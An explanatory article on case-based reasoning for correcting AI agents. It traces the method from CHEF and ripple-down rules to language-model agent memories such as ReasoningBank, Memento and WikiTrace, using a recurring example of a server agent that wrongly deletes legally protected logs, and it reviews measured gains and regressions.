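# Case-based reasoning as a way to correct AI agents, and how it fails

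## What is case-based reasoning, and how can past fixes correct an agent?

In case-based reasoning, an artificial intelligence program solves a new problem by searching a store of old ones for the most similar and starting from the solution that worked then. The method grew out of research on human memory at Yale University, where Roger Schank and his students studied how one situation reminds people of another. In the early 1980s, Janet Kolodner, a member of Schank's group, built what was arguably the first such program. It answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State.

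People reason this way all the time, often about their mistakes. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994), the survey that gave the field its standard description, gives the example of a drilling engineer who has been through two blowouts. When the measurements at a well match those from one of the blowouts, the engineer remembers what went wrong and avoids repeating it.

Language-model agents have renewed interest in this use of memory. Such an agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that pursues a task over many steps by using tools or acting in an environment, for example by browsing the web, editing code or running commands on a server. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and ordinary use doesn't change them. An engineer who corrects the agent therefore can't expect it to do better next time unless the correction is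 stored outside the model. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a critical limitation of agents, which take each task in isolation and repeat earlier errors. A searchable store of past mistakes and fixes is one remedy.

### What the store holds

Suppose a company uses an agent to look after its servers. In Case A, the disk fills up on a build server, which compiles the company's software. The agent deletes old log files, and the engineer on duty approves. In Case B, the disk later fills up on a payments server, and the agent again deletes log files. This time the engineer corrects it, explaining that the law requires the company to keep those logs and that the agent should have archived them.

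A *case* is a stored record of a situation, what the agent did in it, how it turned out and, where there was one, the correction. The *correction* is the part that tells the agent what it should have done instead, and ideally why. All the cases that an agent can search make up its *case base*, which papers on language-model agents usually call memory. Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli (2025), in *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents*, write a case as four parts,

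$$c = (P, S, O, M)$$

where $P$ describes the problem, $S$ the solution and $O$ the outcome, and $M$ holds further data such as the date and the origin of the record.

The outcome is easy to leave out, but a case is much less useful without it. Ordinary document search doesn't track outcomes. *Springdrift* (2026), a paper on software for running agents over long periods, points out that such a search treats a record that has led to ten failures exactly like one that has led to ten successes. Without their outcomes, Cases A and B are nearly the same record of a full disk and deleted logs.

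Knowing that an action failed isn't enough to know what to do instead. If Case B held only the verdict "wrong", the agent might delete different files next time, or leave the disk full. *CounterMem* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) addresses this by searching for a better action. After an action fails, the system tries up to four small variations on it from a copy of the original state, scores them with an automatic checker such as a test suite, and can store a variation that scores better. Each record contains the situation, the original action, the improved action, the results of the checks, the conditions for reuse, and a statistic on how well the record worked when reused.

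The paper's example is a database query. The request asks for people aged at least 18, the agent writes "age > 18", and the checker confirms that "age >= 18" gives a better result. The record limits this correction to requests that include the boundary value. A later request for people strictly above 18 looks almost identical, but applying the correction there would introduce an error. In Case B, no test suite would have produced the correction, because it required someone who knew the law.

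The condition in the database record is an attempt to write down the correction's *scope*. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) define the scope of a history of interaction $H$, written $\mathrm{sc}(H)$, as the set of situations in which $H$ warrants the preference or procedure that the agent learned from it. A stored record may state this scope wrongly or not at all. In Case B, the engineer's reason makes the scope clear, since the correction covers logs that the law protects, on any machine. If the engineer had typed only "don't delete these, archive them", the agent would have had to guess whether "these" meant payment logs, everything on that server, or logs in general.

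Agents keep their experience in more or less processed form. The rawest is the *trajectory*, the full record of an agent's actions and observations on one task, which Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, write as

$$\tau = (s_0, o_0, a_0, s_1, o_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T)$$

with $s$ for the states of the environment, $o$ for what the agent observes and $a$ for what it does. Trajectories are faithful but long, and they use up the limited amount of text that a model can read at once. Many systems therefore store *lessons*: short rules, notes or procedures that the agent infers from one or more trajectories. In ReasoningBank a lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a body, and the agent draws lessons from failures as well as successes. From Case B it might write "check legal retention duties before deleting logs", or it might write "never delete logs on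 payments servers". Both fit the episode. The rule about payments servers has the wrong scope, and nothing in the episode itself will reveal that.

### The four-step cycle

Aamodt and Plaza describe the method as a cycle of four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. *Retrieve* finds the stored case or cases most similar to the new problem. *Reuse* applies the old solution to the new problem, either by copying it or by adapting it to the differences between the two. Adaptation used to be the hard part. It usually needed hand-written rules, and David Leake reported in *CBR in Context* (1996) that many developers had left it to the user. In a language-model agent, the software puts the retrieved text into the model's instructions, and the model adapts it to the current task.

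The *revise* step tests the proposed solution and repairs it if it fails. Human corrections normally enter at this step. Aamodt and Plaza list three ways to test a solution: carry it out in the real world, run it in a simulation, or ask a teacher. Either the program or the user can make the repair. In Case B, the engineer did both the testing and the repair, judging the deletion wrong and supplying the archive as the repair.

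It can take a long time to learn whether a fix worked. Aamodt and Plaza mention medical treatments whose success or failure may take months to appear, and they say a program that stores such a case in the meantime must mark it as not yet evaluated. Similarly, deleting a payment log frees disk space immediately, but the mistake causes trouble only when an auditor asks for the file.

*Retain* means choosing what to keep from the episode, what form to store it in, and how to label it so that a later search will find it. Failures belong in the store too, either as separate cases or within the record of the whole problem. A person can control what gets stored. *Case-based reasoning is a methodology not a technology* (Watson, 1999) describes Wayland, a program that suggested machine settings for aluminum die casting using records of some 200 earlier dies. An engineer entered a new case only after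 the casting had succeeded in practice.

The cycle can also run without a person. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, restate it for a language-model agent, whose behavior they sum up in one equation:

$$\pi(a \mid s, M) = \sum_{c \in M} \mu(c \mid s, M)\; p_{\mathrm{LLM}}(a \mid s, c)$$

The left side is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ when its case base is $M$. For each case $c$, the right side multiplies the probability $\mu$ of retrieving $c$ by the probability that the language model chooses $a$ after reading $c$, then sums over all cases. So an agent can go wrong by retrieving the wrong case or by misusing the right one. Because the language model stays fixed, all the learning happens in the case base and the retrieval policy $\mu$.

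In this scheme a numerical reward replaces the teacher, and the agent stores each step as a situation, an action and a reward. This record shows how well the action scored, but not what the agent should have done instead. Ouyang and colleagues have a language model judge whether each attempt succeeded, without a reference answer. Either method would have caught the mistake on the payments server only if the reward or the judge took the law into account.

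### How a program measures resemblance

*Retrieval*, the choice of which stored cases or lessons to consult, needs a measure of likeness. The classic technique is called nearest neighbor, and Watson gives its usual formula:

$$\mathrm{Similarity}(T, S) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f(T_i, S_i) \times w_i$$

Here $T$ is the new case, $S$ is a stored one and $n$ is the number of attributes that describe each. The function $f$ scores how well the two cases match on attribute $i$, and the weight $w_i$ is how much that attribute matters. In Wayland, for example, an important attribute was the number of parts that a die makes at once. *Retrieval, reuse, revision and retention in case-based reasoning* (Lopez de Mantaras, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) says the weights may come from an expert, the user or a learning procedure. Programs usually scale the total to run from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (an exact match).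 The program then returns the $k$ most similar cases, where $k$ is chosen in advance, or every case above a threshold.

Language-model agents mostly store running text, which has no attributes to match one by one. They compare *embeddings* instead. An embedding is a list of numbers standing for a text, and the model that computes it tends to give texts with similar meanings lists that lie close together. The common measure of closeness is the cosine similarity, which Hatalis and colleagues write as

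$$\mathrm{sim}(q, P) = \frac{E(q) \cdot E(P)}{\lVert E(q) \rVert \, \lVert E(P) \rVert}$$

where $E(q)$ is the embedding of the new problem and $E(P)$ that of a stored one. The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the lists, taken as arrows in space, so that only their directions count. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles.

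With a weighted sum, an engineer could make "the law protects these files" count for more than the server's name, provided that someone had recorded legal status as an attribute. Nobody sets weights in the second formula, which uses embeddings, so the relative importance of the two depends on how the embedding model was trained. Neither formula has a term for whether the old fix would be right in the new situation. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues note that several researchers have questioned the premise that the most similar cases are the most useful.

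### Two assumptions about the world

Expecting a similar past case to be useful rests on two assumptions, which Leake sets out in *CBR in Context*. The first is that the world is regular, so similar problems have similar solutions. The second is that the types of problem an agent meets tend to recur, so future problems will resemble past ones. Leake and Wilson (1999) call these problem-solution regularity and problem-distribution regularity. For the agent on the servers, the first means that disks that fill up in similar circumstances need similar treatment, and the second means that disks will keep filling up in ways the case base already covers.

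There is decent support for the idea that similar problems have similar solutions. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues cite a demonstration that it holds in expectation for simple scenarios, along with empirical confirmation in many practical domains. "In expectation" means on average, so a past fix can still be wrong for an exceptional case, such as a company's legally protected log. Leake and Wilson stress that neither this regularity nor the recurrence of similar problems is assured, and that a case base that works well at first may stop working when the users, tasks or environment change. Correction by retrieval fails either because one of these regularities doesn't hold or because the case base is corrupted, where the agent has saved its own errors or an attacker has planted false records.

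### Case, rule or retraining

The engineer could instead have delivered the correction from Case B as a written rule or by retraining the model. A written rule in the agent's standing instructions is present during every task, but somebody has to foresee and describe the situations it must cover. Retraining changes the model's weights through further training on examples or rewards, and the change then acts without any lookup. Zhou and colleagues note that retraining takes a great deal of computing and data and risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages old abilities. A stored case leaves the weights unchanged, and an engineer can add one in a minute and read it back a year later. But it has no effect unless a search retrieves it.

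### The disk fills up again

Now the build server's disk is full again. This time its log files include legally protected records, which someone copied there during a migration. The agent should archive those records and can delete the ordinary logs as before.

Case A matches on the machine, the fault and the kind of file, and it ended in approval. Case B comes from a different machine with a different job, but it contains the deciding fact, that the law forbids deleting certain logs. Whether the agent reads Case B depends on what it knows when it searches. If it searches for "build server, disk full" before looking inside the files, nothing in that query favors Case B over Case A.

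## How did earlier systems turn a mistake into a lasting correction?

An agent that searches its memory for "build server, disk full" may miss the relevant case. Two approaches from the 1980s addressed this problem by storing each correction with the reason for it. CHEF, a program that planned recipes, worked out the reason itself, while ripple-down rules, a method for maintaining medical software, relied on an expert to supply it.

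### CHEF and the soggy broccoli

*Case-based Planning* (Hammond, 1986) describes CHEF, a program that started with ten Szechwan recipes and wrote new ones by altering old ones. A user asked for a dish by listing goals, such as a stir-fry with beef and broccoli. CHEF found the recipe that met most of them and changed it to meet the rest. It then ran the new recipe in a simulator, which Hammond treats as the program's real world. The simulator applied hand-written rules such as "liquids make things wet" and produced a table of the resulting tastes and textures.

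CHEF had no recipe for beef and broccoli, so it took one for beef with green beans and replaced the beans with broccoli. In the simulator's table the beef was tender, as it should be, but the broccoli was soggy. One of the recipe's goals was crisp broccoli, so CHEF marked the recipe as a failure.

It then looked for the cause by tracing the simulator's record backward from the bad result. A fixed list of questions guided the search:

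- What went wrong, and what should have happened instead?
- Which step should have produced the right result?
- What condition spoiled that step, and what caused the condition?
- Did the condition, or the step that caused it, serve any goal of the recipe?

Here the step was stir-frying everything in one pan for three minutes. The beef gave off 4.8 teaspoons of liquid, which softened the broccoli. The last question keeps the repair from damaging the rest of the recipe. The liquid wasn't part of the intended dish, so CHEF could remove it, but it had to keep the beef.

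CHEF stored general repair strategies under descriptions of the causal problems they solve. The description in this case was roughly "a side effect of one step ruins the conditions for another". One strategy under it was to add a step that would remove the liquid as it formed, but CHEF had no such step. It instead used a strategy that split the stir-frying in two, so the new plan cooked the broccoli and the beef separately and combined them at the end.

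Hammond gives a fuller record of how CHEF chose between repairs for a strawberry soufflé that failed to rise. Pulping the strawberries had added 2.4 teaspoons of liquid to the batter, too much for the amount of whipped egg. Five strategies applied, and four of them led to changes CHEF could make, including draining the strawberries, using preserves and adding egg white. CHEF chose to add egg white because its rules of thumb favored small changes, such as using more of an ingredient already in the recipe. It then ran the repaired recipe through the simulator again, since a repair can cause a new failure.

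### How CHEF predicted the next failure

After repairing a recipe, CHEF stored the new version, labeled with the goals it met and the failure it avoided. It also stored a warning linked to the features that had caused the failure. For beef and broccoli, those features were a meat and a crisp vegetable in the same stir-fry.

Later a user asked for a stir-fry with chicken and snow peas. CHEF checked the request against its warnings before it looked for a recipe. Chicken is a meat and snow peas are a crisp vegetable, so it predicted soggy snow peas and searched for a recipe that avoided soggy vegetables. It found beef and broccoli, replaced the beef with chicken and the broccoli with snow peas, and kept the steps that cooked them separately. A search by ingredient would have favored the ginger chicken among its original ten recipes, and adding snow peas to that recipe would probably have repeated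 the mistake.

In *Learning to Anticipate and Avoid Planning Problems Through the Explanation of Failures* (1986), Hammond calls this approach "anticipate and avoid", in contrast to the "create and debug" approach of other planners, which repaired each failure as it occurred. In the example of the full disk, the agent's query describes only the machine and the fault. CHEF predicted the likely failure before searching and added it to the query, so the search could find a case that looked quite different on the surface.

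### What a causal index buys, and what it costs

Many learning programs of the time compared a series of examples and kept whatever features recurred. Hammond objects that a feature can recur without being relevant. IPP, a program that read news stories about terrorism, concluded that attacks by the Irish Republican Army always kill two people, because two people had died in every such story it had read. CHEF could learn from a single failure by explaining its cause. The redness of the strawberries played no part in the explanation of the fallen soufflé, so CHEF did not treat it as a warning sign.

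A causal index can also cover cases that a category would miss. When a user asked for a soufflé flavored with kirsch, a cherry brandy, CHEF predicted the same failure. Kirsch isn't a fruit, but CHEF had attributed the earlier failure to extra liquid, which kirsch also adds.

Explaining failures this way requires a causal model of the whole domain. CHEF could explain a failure only with rules that Hammond had written. It also read the cause from the record of the same simulator that had produced the failure, so its explanation was very unlikely to be wrong. Few agents have such a record. In a real kitchen, the cook sees only the soggy broccoli. To explain Case B this way, the agent on the servers would need a model that connects deleting a payment log to a legal duty and to an audit months later.

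Even when CHEF had explained a mistake correctly, it could carry the fix into a recipe that didn't need it. When the only soufflé it knew was strawberry, a user asked for a chocolate one. CHEF replaced the strawberries but kept the extra egg white, which was there only to balance their juice, and the soufflé came out dry. By contrast, when its first duck dumplings were greasy, CHEF added a step to remove the fat and stored that step under "duck". When it later adapted the recipe for chicken, it removed the step along with the duck. CHEF seems not to have linked the egg white to the strawberries in this way.

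CHEF created 21 new recipes in all. Hammond chose the requests, some to make the program fail and others to test what it had learned from failing. The thesis therefore shows that the mechanism works in a small domain, but it does not measure how often the warnings would be right in a larger one.

### Why the maintainers of GARVAN-ES1 gave up on general rules

Ripple-down rules grew out of the difficulty of maintaining GARVAN-ES1, an expert system (a program that applies if-then rules obtained from a specialist). It interpreted thyroid tests at the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney and added clinical comments to the reports sent to family doctors. It was among the first four medical expert systems to reach routine use, according to *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009). Its staff kept correcting it from 1984 until at least 1989. In such a program, changing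 a rule to fix one report can introduce errors into others that the rule had been getting right, and the risk grows with the number of rules.

Paul Compton and Bob Jansen, who published the method from 1988 on, traced the trouble to the way experts explain themselves. They argue that experts justify their decisions and never report how they reached them. The justification varies with the context. It is accurate enough where the expert gives it, but difficulties begin when someone takes it out of that context and makes it a general rule.

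Their method keeps each justification in the context where it arose. The rules form a tree, with the exceptions to each rule below it. The program starts at the top, follows the rules that apply, and takes its conclusion from the last one. It stores each rule with its *cornerstone case*, the case that led the expert to add the rule.

When an expert rejects a conclusion, the program shows the cornerstone case of the rule that produced it. The expert gives the right conclusion and selects at least one feature that separates the new case from the old one. The program then adds a new rule, with the selected features as its condition, as an exception to the old one. In the purest form of the method, nobody edits or deletes an old rule.

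### Three corrections on the servers

Suppose the agent on the company's servers worked this way, treating each set of log files as a case. Its top rule, to delete the old logs when the disk is full, comes from Case A, the build server.

In Case B the agent applies that rule to the payments server, and the engineer objects. The program shows Case A for comparison. The two cases differ in the server's name, its job and the legal status of the logs. The engineer selects the legal status, which produces rule 1.

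Case C concerns payment logs whose legal retention period has expired. Under Rule 1, the agent would archive them, but the company's privacy policy requires such records to be deleted. The program shows Case B, and the engineer selects the expired period.

In Case D, someone has broken into a web server. Its logs are ordinary, so rule 1 doesn't apply and the agent is about to delete them. The engineer stops the agent because the logs are evidence. The program shows Case A again, and this time the engineer selects the open security investigation.

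| Rule | When the program checks it | Condition | Action | Cornerstone case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always | The disk is full | Delete the old logs | A |
| 1 | Rule 0 holds | The law protects the logs | Archive them | B |
| 2 | Rules 0 and 1 hold | The legal period has ended | Delete them | C |
| 3 | Rule 0 holds and rule 1 doesn't | A security investigation is open | Leave them and call the engineer | D |

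None of these corrections changes the answer to an earlier case. Rule 3 can't affect Case A, where there was no investigation. It can't affect Case B either, because the program never reaches rule 3 when rule 1 holds. Compton and Jansen also had the program recheck every cornerstone case after each change.

The guarantee covers only stored cases. Rule 0 may have correctly handled hundreds of other disks that nobody recorded, and a badly chosen exception could change the answer for some of them.

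The tree also handles the build server whose disk holds both ordinary and legally protected logs. Rule 1 archives the protected logs and rule 0 deletes the others, provided that the software looks up each file's legal status. This works only because the engineer chose legal status as the condition that separates Case B from Case A. The program would also have accepted "It is a payments server", and the agent would then have deleted the protected logs on the build server.

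The method requires a difference between two cases, but that difference need not be the cause. In an example from Richards, an expert has taught the program that an animal with black spots is a leopard. When a spotted toad turns up, the expert adds an exception for short back legs. The program now classifies an animal as a leopard if it has black spots and doesn't have short back legs. This rule correctly sorts the animals seen so far, but it isn't how a zoologist would define a leopard.

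Keeping corrections local can also mean making the same correction more than once. Suppose a break-in affects a server that holds expired payment logs. The program goes from rule 0 to rule 1 to rule 2 and deletes the logs. It never checks rule 3, so the engineer has to make the correction about investigations again.

Richards describes similar repetition in a later version of the method, which can give several conclusions for one case. Studies of that version found that two or three corrections were usually enough, and commercial products can copy an exception to every rule that would make the same mistake. A repeated mistake takes up a minute in a laboratory where a pathologist reads each comment before it goes out, but it does much more damage when an agent has already deleted the evidence.

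### What happened in hospital laboratories

The first such system in routine use was PEIRS, which wrote comments on chemical pathology results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from about 1991 to 1995. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, a survey of deployed systems, reports that it grew to about 2,000 rules. A registrar, a doctor training as a specialist, wrote the rules, adding all but about 200 of them after the system had gone into use. The laboratory issued some 500 reports a day, about 100 of them with comments, and a pathologist checked the comments. The hospital stopped using PEIRS when a new information system couldn't exchange cases with it.

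Pacific Knowledge Systems, a company founded by members of the group behind PEIRS, later sold the method to laboratories. A pathologist typically needs a minute or two to add a rule. One set of rules grew to 3,000 over eight years, and adding them took about 28 hours in the first year and about ten hours or less in each later year. According to Richards, the time per rule doesn't rise even when a system has thousands of rules. This makes sense, because a pathologist who objects to a comment has usually already seen what makes it wrong and only has to select it on the screen.

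There is much less evidence on errors. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* gives no error rate for PEIRS. *Ripple Down Rules*, a University of New South Wales web page, mentions a laboratory that had built over 16,000 rules while processing over six million patient reports, or roughly one new rule for every 375 reports. This ratio is not an error rate, because some rules presumably added a comment where there had been none, and errors that nobody noticed produced no rule.

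Errors may also have become harder to notice, because more than 80 percent of patient-specific reports across the company's customers now go out without a human check. Many of these figures come from the company, in which Compton holds a small stake.

Researchers have tried to make the programs flag cases they may not be able to handle. One version Richards describes recorded the values seen with each conclusion and warned the pathologist when a new case's values fell outside them. It needed extra knowledge to avoid pointless checks, such as looking for an ovulation status in a male patient.

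A project at IBM gives some reason to think that an expert's reasons carry over to new situations better than statistical patterns do. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* describes how the project compared ripple-down rules with a commercial tool and two machine-learning methods at cleaning up Indian street addresses. All four did about equally well on addresses from the area that had supplied the training data. On addresses from all over India, the ripple-down rules did much better, presumably because the people who wrote them understood what an address should look like. This is only one comparison, and it was reported by advocates of the method.

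### A correction with its reason attached

CHEF and ripple-down rules both store a correction with the reason it holds. CHEF derives the reason from a causal model, so it can apply a fix to a dish that shares no main ingredient with the original, but only in a domain that someone has modeled. Ripple-down rules work without such a model, but an expert has to notice the error and name a good feature, and that feature determines how widely the correction applies.

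In both systems, the reason affects what the program does. CHEF uses the reason to decide which recipe to retrieve, and a ripple-down program tests it before applying the exception. If Case B were stored either way, then whenever a disk filled up on any server, the software would check whether the law protects the logs.

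## How do language-model agents reuse past corrections, and how much does it help?

CHEF and ripple-down rules apply a correction only after testing a stored condition. Most language-model agents have no such test, so the model has to work out whether a retrieved correction applies. A memory of this kind takes little work to build, but the agent can ignore a good correction or follow a bad one.

*Memory-assisted prompt editing to improve GPT-3 after deployment* (2022) describes MemPrompt, an early system that gave OpenAI's GPT-3 model a memory of users' corrections. GPT-3 answered each question and stated how it had understood the question. In one case, it took a sentence about a grieving man who "has started using again" to be about spending money. A user who saw this could explain that the sentence was about drugs. MemPrompt saved such feedback and added it to the prompt when a similar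 question came in.

In Reflexion (2023), an agent that failed at a task wrote its own summary of what had gone wrong and used it in later decisions, according to Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) in *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning*. Many later systems also have a model write the lessons.

### How ReasoningBank turns a finished task into a lesson

ReasoningBank, the memory that Ouyang and colleagues designed, runs without human feedback. It handles each task in five steps:

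1. The software records the agent's reasoning and actions.
2. The agent's own language model acts as a judge. It reads the request, the record and the final state of the web page, and labels the attempt a success or a failure.
3. The model writes up to three lessons. After a success it explains why the approach worked, and after a failure it looks for the cause and a way to prevent it.
4. The software stores the lessons with an embedding of the request. It never merges or deletes old ones.
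5. When a new request arrives, the software finds the past request with the highest cosine similarity and adds its lessons to the agent's standing instructions. It also tells the agent to discuss, at each step, whether it wants to use each lesson.

The search compares the new request with past ones and doesn't use the text of the lessons. If the new request is "free up space on the build server", the search will retrieve a lesson about legal retention only if the agent learned it from a similar request.

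Step 3 prompts the model for lessons that don't depend on a particular website or request. In Case B, that would discourage a rule about payments servers, but it could also produce "never delete logs", which is far too broad.

On a set of shopping tasks, the judge labeled runs correctly only 72.7 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues then simulated judges of different accuracy and found that success rates were similar when the judge was between 70 and 90 percent accurate. This suggests that labeling errors in that range have little effect on average success, but a mislabeled run can still produce a lesson that leads the agent to repeat the error.

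Ouyang and colleagues tested the system on WebArena, a set of web tasks such as running an online shop or using a forum. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 40.5 percent of 684 tasks without memory and 48.8 percent with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 46.7 to 53.9 percent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 41.7 to 46.3 percent. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs, Flash gained 4.6 percentage points and Pro gained 3.4. In one shopping task, a user asked for the date of their first purchase. Without memory, the agent checked only the recent orders and gave the latest date. With a lesson from memory about checking the full order history, it found the right date.

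Most of this improvement seems to come from remembering successes. On the 187 shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 39.0 percent without memory, 46.5 percent with lessons from successful runs, and 49.7 percent with lessons from failed runs as well. The lessons from failures added 3.2 points, or about six tasks. Agent Workflow Memory, an earlier system that extracts routines from successful runs, fell from 44.4 to 42.2 percent when Ouyang and colleagues gave it failed runs too, so failed runs may be of little use until they are turned into advice.

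The success rate fell from 49.7 percent when agents retrieved lessons from one past task to 46.0 percent with two and 44.4 percent with four. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the extra lessons introduced conflicts or noise.

### How Memento learns which cases to retrieve

Cosine similarity ranks cases by how closely they resemble the new task, whether or not they have ever helped. Zhou and colleagues tried to predict which cases will help. Their system, Memento, answers questions by searching the web. A planner splits each question into subtasks, and a second model carries them out. Each stored case holds the question, the plan and whether the answer was right, and the planner receives failed plans as well as successful ones.

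A small neural network estimates $Q(s, c)$, the probability that the planner will succeed on question $s$ after reading case $c$. After each attempt, the software compares this estimate with the result $r$, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. It then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -r \log Q(s,c) - (1-r)\log\bigl(1 - Q(s,c)\bigr)$$

After a success only the left-hand term remains, and it shrinks as $Q$ approaches 1. After a failure only the right-hand term remains, and it shrinks as $Q$ approaches 0. Zhou and colleagues also work out the best retrieval policy for an objective that rewards both success and variety in the cases chosen:

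$$\mu^*(c \mid s, M) = \frac{\exp\bigl(Q^*(s, M, c)/\alpha\bigr)}{\sum_{c' \in M} \exp\bigl(Q^*(s, M, c')/\alpha\bigr)}$$

Here $Q^*$ is the value of retrieving a case under the best policy, and a larger $\alpha$ spreads the choice over more cases. In practice, Memento retrieves the cases with the highest estimated values. On the company's servers, such a network could learn to retrieve Case B for every full disk if the agent did better after reading it, even though Case A looks more similar.

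The measured advantage of reusing cases is small. After five rounds on a collection of research questions, Memento's accuracy was 85.44 percent with learned retrieval, 84.85 percent with cosine similarity and 84.47 percent with no cases. The version without cases had started at 78.65 percent, so most of the improvement over the five rounds can't have come from the case base.

Other tests in the same paper show a larger effect. On that collection, the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the reference answers, rose from 59.9 without cases to 63.6 with one and 64.5 with four. On three sets of questions unlike those in memory, cases added between 4.7 and 9.6 points. These results are hard to reconcile with the tiny differences after five rounds.

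### When the user says only "right" or "wrong"

A busy user may not bother to explain a mistake. *Capturing LLM Cases for RAG Reuse* (Yin and Leake, 2026) tested a memory called PRIM that needs only a verdict on each answer. When an answer is wrong, PRIM prompts the model to explain why, then stores the question, answer, verdict and explanation. For each new question, it adds the most similar past exchange to the prompt.

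Yin and Leake gave six models multiple-choice questions in history, science and math. The memory made a statistically significant difference in four of the 18 combinations of model and subject. The largest difference was in math, where the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 went from 78.8 to 90.9 percent. Accuracy changed by less than three percentage points in 15 of the 18 combinations, and GPT-3.5 got slightly worse at science.

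In another version of the test, the model got a second try after each wrong answer, and the program stored only exchanges that ended in a right answer. This version did significantly better than the basic one in three combinations and slightly worse in six.

Yin and Leake looked more closely at GPT-4.1 nano's answers to 687 history questions. With the second-try memory, it got 23 questions right that it had missed without any memory, but its total rose by only 11. It must have missed 12 questions that it had answered correctly without memory.

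### Gain and regression

An average score hides those 12 new errors. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, measure the two effects separately. Let $B$ be the outcome of a task without memory and $M$ the outcome with it, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Then

$$\text{Gain} = \Pr(M = 1 \mid B = 0), \qquad \text{Regression} = \Pr(M = 0 \mid B = 1)$$

*Gain* is the share of failures that memory turns into successes, and *regression* is the share of successes that it turns into failures. Without memory, GPT-4.1 nano answered about 564 history questions correctly and missed about 123. With memory, it corrected 23 of the misses, a gain of 19 percent, and got 12 of the previously correct answers wrong, a regression of 2 percent.

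Whether a memory is worth having depends on how good the agent already is. Suppose the agent solves a share $p$ of its tasks without memory, and write $g$ for gain and $r$ for regression. With memory it keeps $p(1-r)$ and adds $(1-p)g$, so its success rate changes by

$$\Delta = p(1-r) + (1-p)g - p = (1-p)\,g - p\,r$$

Memory helps only when $(1-p)g$ is greater than $pr$, or equivalently when

$$\frac{g}{r} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

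An agent that solves half its tasks benefits from a memory of past corrections whenever gain, the share of failed tasks the memory fixes, is higher than regression, the share of solved tasks it breaks. If the agent already solves 90 percent of its tasks ($p = 0.9$), gain must be more than nine times regression, because there are nine solved tasks to break for every failed one to fix. At $p = 0.99$, gain must be more than 99 times regression. Gain can't exceed 100 percent, so at $p = 0.9$ a memory that breaks more than about 11 percent of solved tasks does harm even if it fixes every failure. A memory that helped a weak agent can therefore make a stronger one perform worse.

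This calculation assumes that the agent would get the same results again without memory. Language-model agents vary from run to run, so some tasks change outcome by chance. Lee and colleagues ran each task three times without memory, took the majority result as $B$, and then ran the agent three more times, still without memory. On average, the agent failed 9.7 percent of the tasks it had "solved". If rerunning the agent gives a gain of $g_0$ and a regression of $r_0$, the fair condition is

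$$(1-p)(g - g_0) > p\,(r - r_0)$$

The correction matters in one of Lee and colleagues' tests, which has 76 customer-service tasks for an online shop. In an average run, the agent solved 67 tasks with their own system, WikiTrace, and 66 without memory, a difference well within the variation between runs. By majority vote, however, the agent without memory solved 70 tasks and failed six. Against that baseline, WikiTrace appears to cause a net loss, because it fixed an average of 2.3 of the failures and broke 5.3 of the successes.

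ExpeL, an older system that keeps a list of rules from past runs, made the agent worse on the same tasks. It fixed two failures but made the agent fail about nine tasks it had otherwise solved, leaving fewer than 63 solved. Memory helped much more when the agent was weaker to begin with. On 200 crafting tasks based on Minecraft, the agent failed 75 without memory. WikiTrace fixed about 53 of these and caused three new failures.

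### Why memory breaks tasks the agent can solve

To find out what causes regressions, Lee and colleagues collected 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory. The failures occurred with five kinds of memory, including ExpeL, ReasoningBank and WikiTrace itself. A language model compared each failed run with a successful one, found the step where they diverged, and judged whether a stored item had caused the difference.

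| Cause of the failure | Number |
|---|---|
| The item was wrong | 70 |
| The item was sound, but the agent applied it outside its scope | 41 |
| The item applied, but the agent misread or stretched it | 45 |
| The agent followed a sound item and missed a better one | 28 |
| No link to any stored item | 171 |

In 184 cases, or 52 percent, the judge traced the failure to an item the agent had followed. The other 48 percent may include many failures that would have happened anyway. The judge based these labels on the agent's written reasoning, which doesn't always show what caused an action.

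One of the wrong items was a rule from ExpeL for a simulated household task in which the agent has to look at an object under a lamp. According to the rule, the task ends once the lamp is on and the object is beside it, even if the agent isn't holding the object. In fact, the agent must hold it. Following the rule, the agent switched on a lamp next to a vase, declared the task done, and failed.

One of the runs used to derive the rule contradicts it. The lamp was on by the fourth turn, with a pencil beside it, but the task didn't end until the agent picked up the pencil on the eighth turn. A successful run doesn't show which actions mattered, so any system that extracts lessons from it has to guess.

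### Linking each lesson to the run it came from

WikiTrace lets the agent check such a guess. It stores each lesson with a note on when it applies, a link to a summary of why the run succeeded or failed, and a link to the full trajectory. At the start of a task, the agent sees every lesson, along with pointers to the three most similar past runs. WikiTrace instructs the agent to open the source when a lesson lacks a necessary detail, comes from a failed run or conflicts with another lesson, and whenever an action fails.

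Lee and colleagues tested this in simulated households, science experiments, Minecraft crafting, phone apps and customer service. The agent's average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with unlinked lessons and 90.2 with linked lessons. Regression was 6.5 percent with unlinked lessons and 4.5 percent with linked ones, compared with 9.7 percent from rerunning the agent. So a good memory can also make an agent more consistent on tasks it can already do.

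The links from lessons to their sources helped mainly by exposing bad lessons. Wrong or out-of-scope items caused 26 of the failures when the agent had only the lessons, and 13 when it could also check the sources. The number of misused items rose from two to six, so an agent can still misread a lesson when it has access to the evidence. Checking helped most when an action had just failed and the agent was looking for a specific fact, such as the format of a command. In those cases, WikiTrace scored 17.3 points higher than the same lessons without links. WikiTrace cost 17 percent more per task to run.

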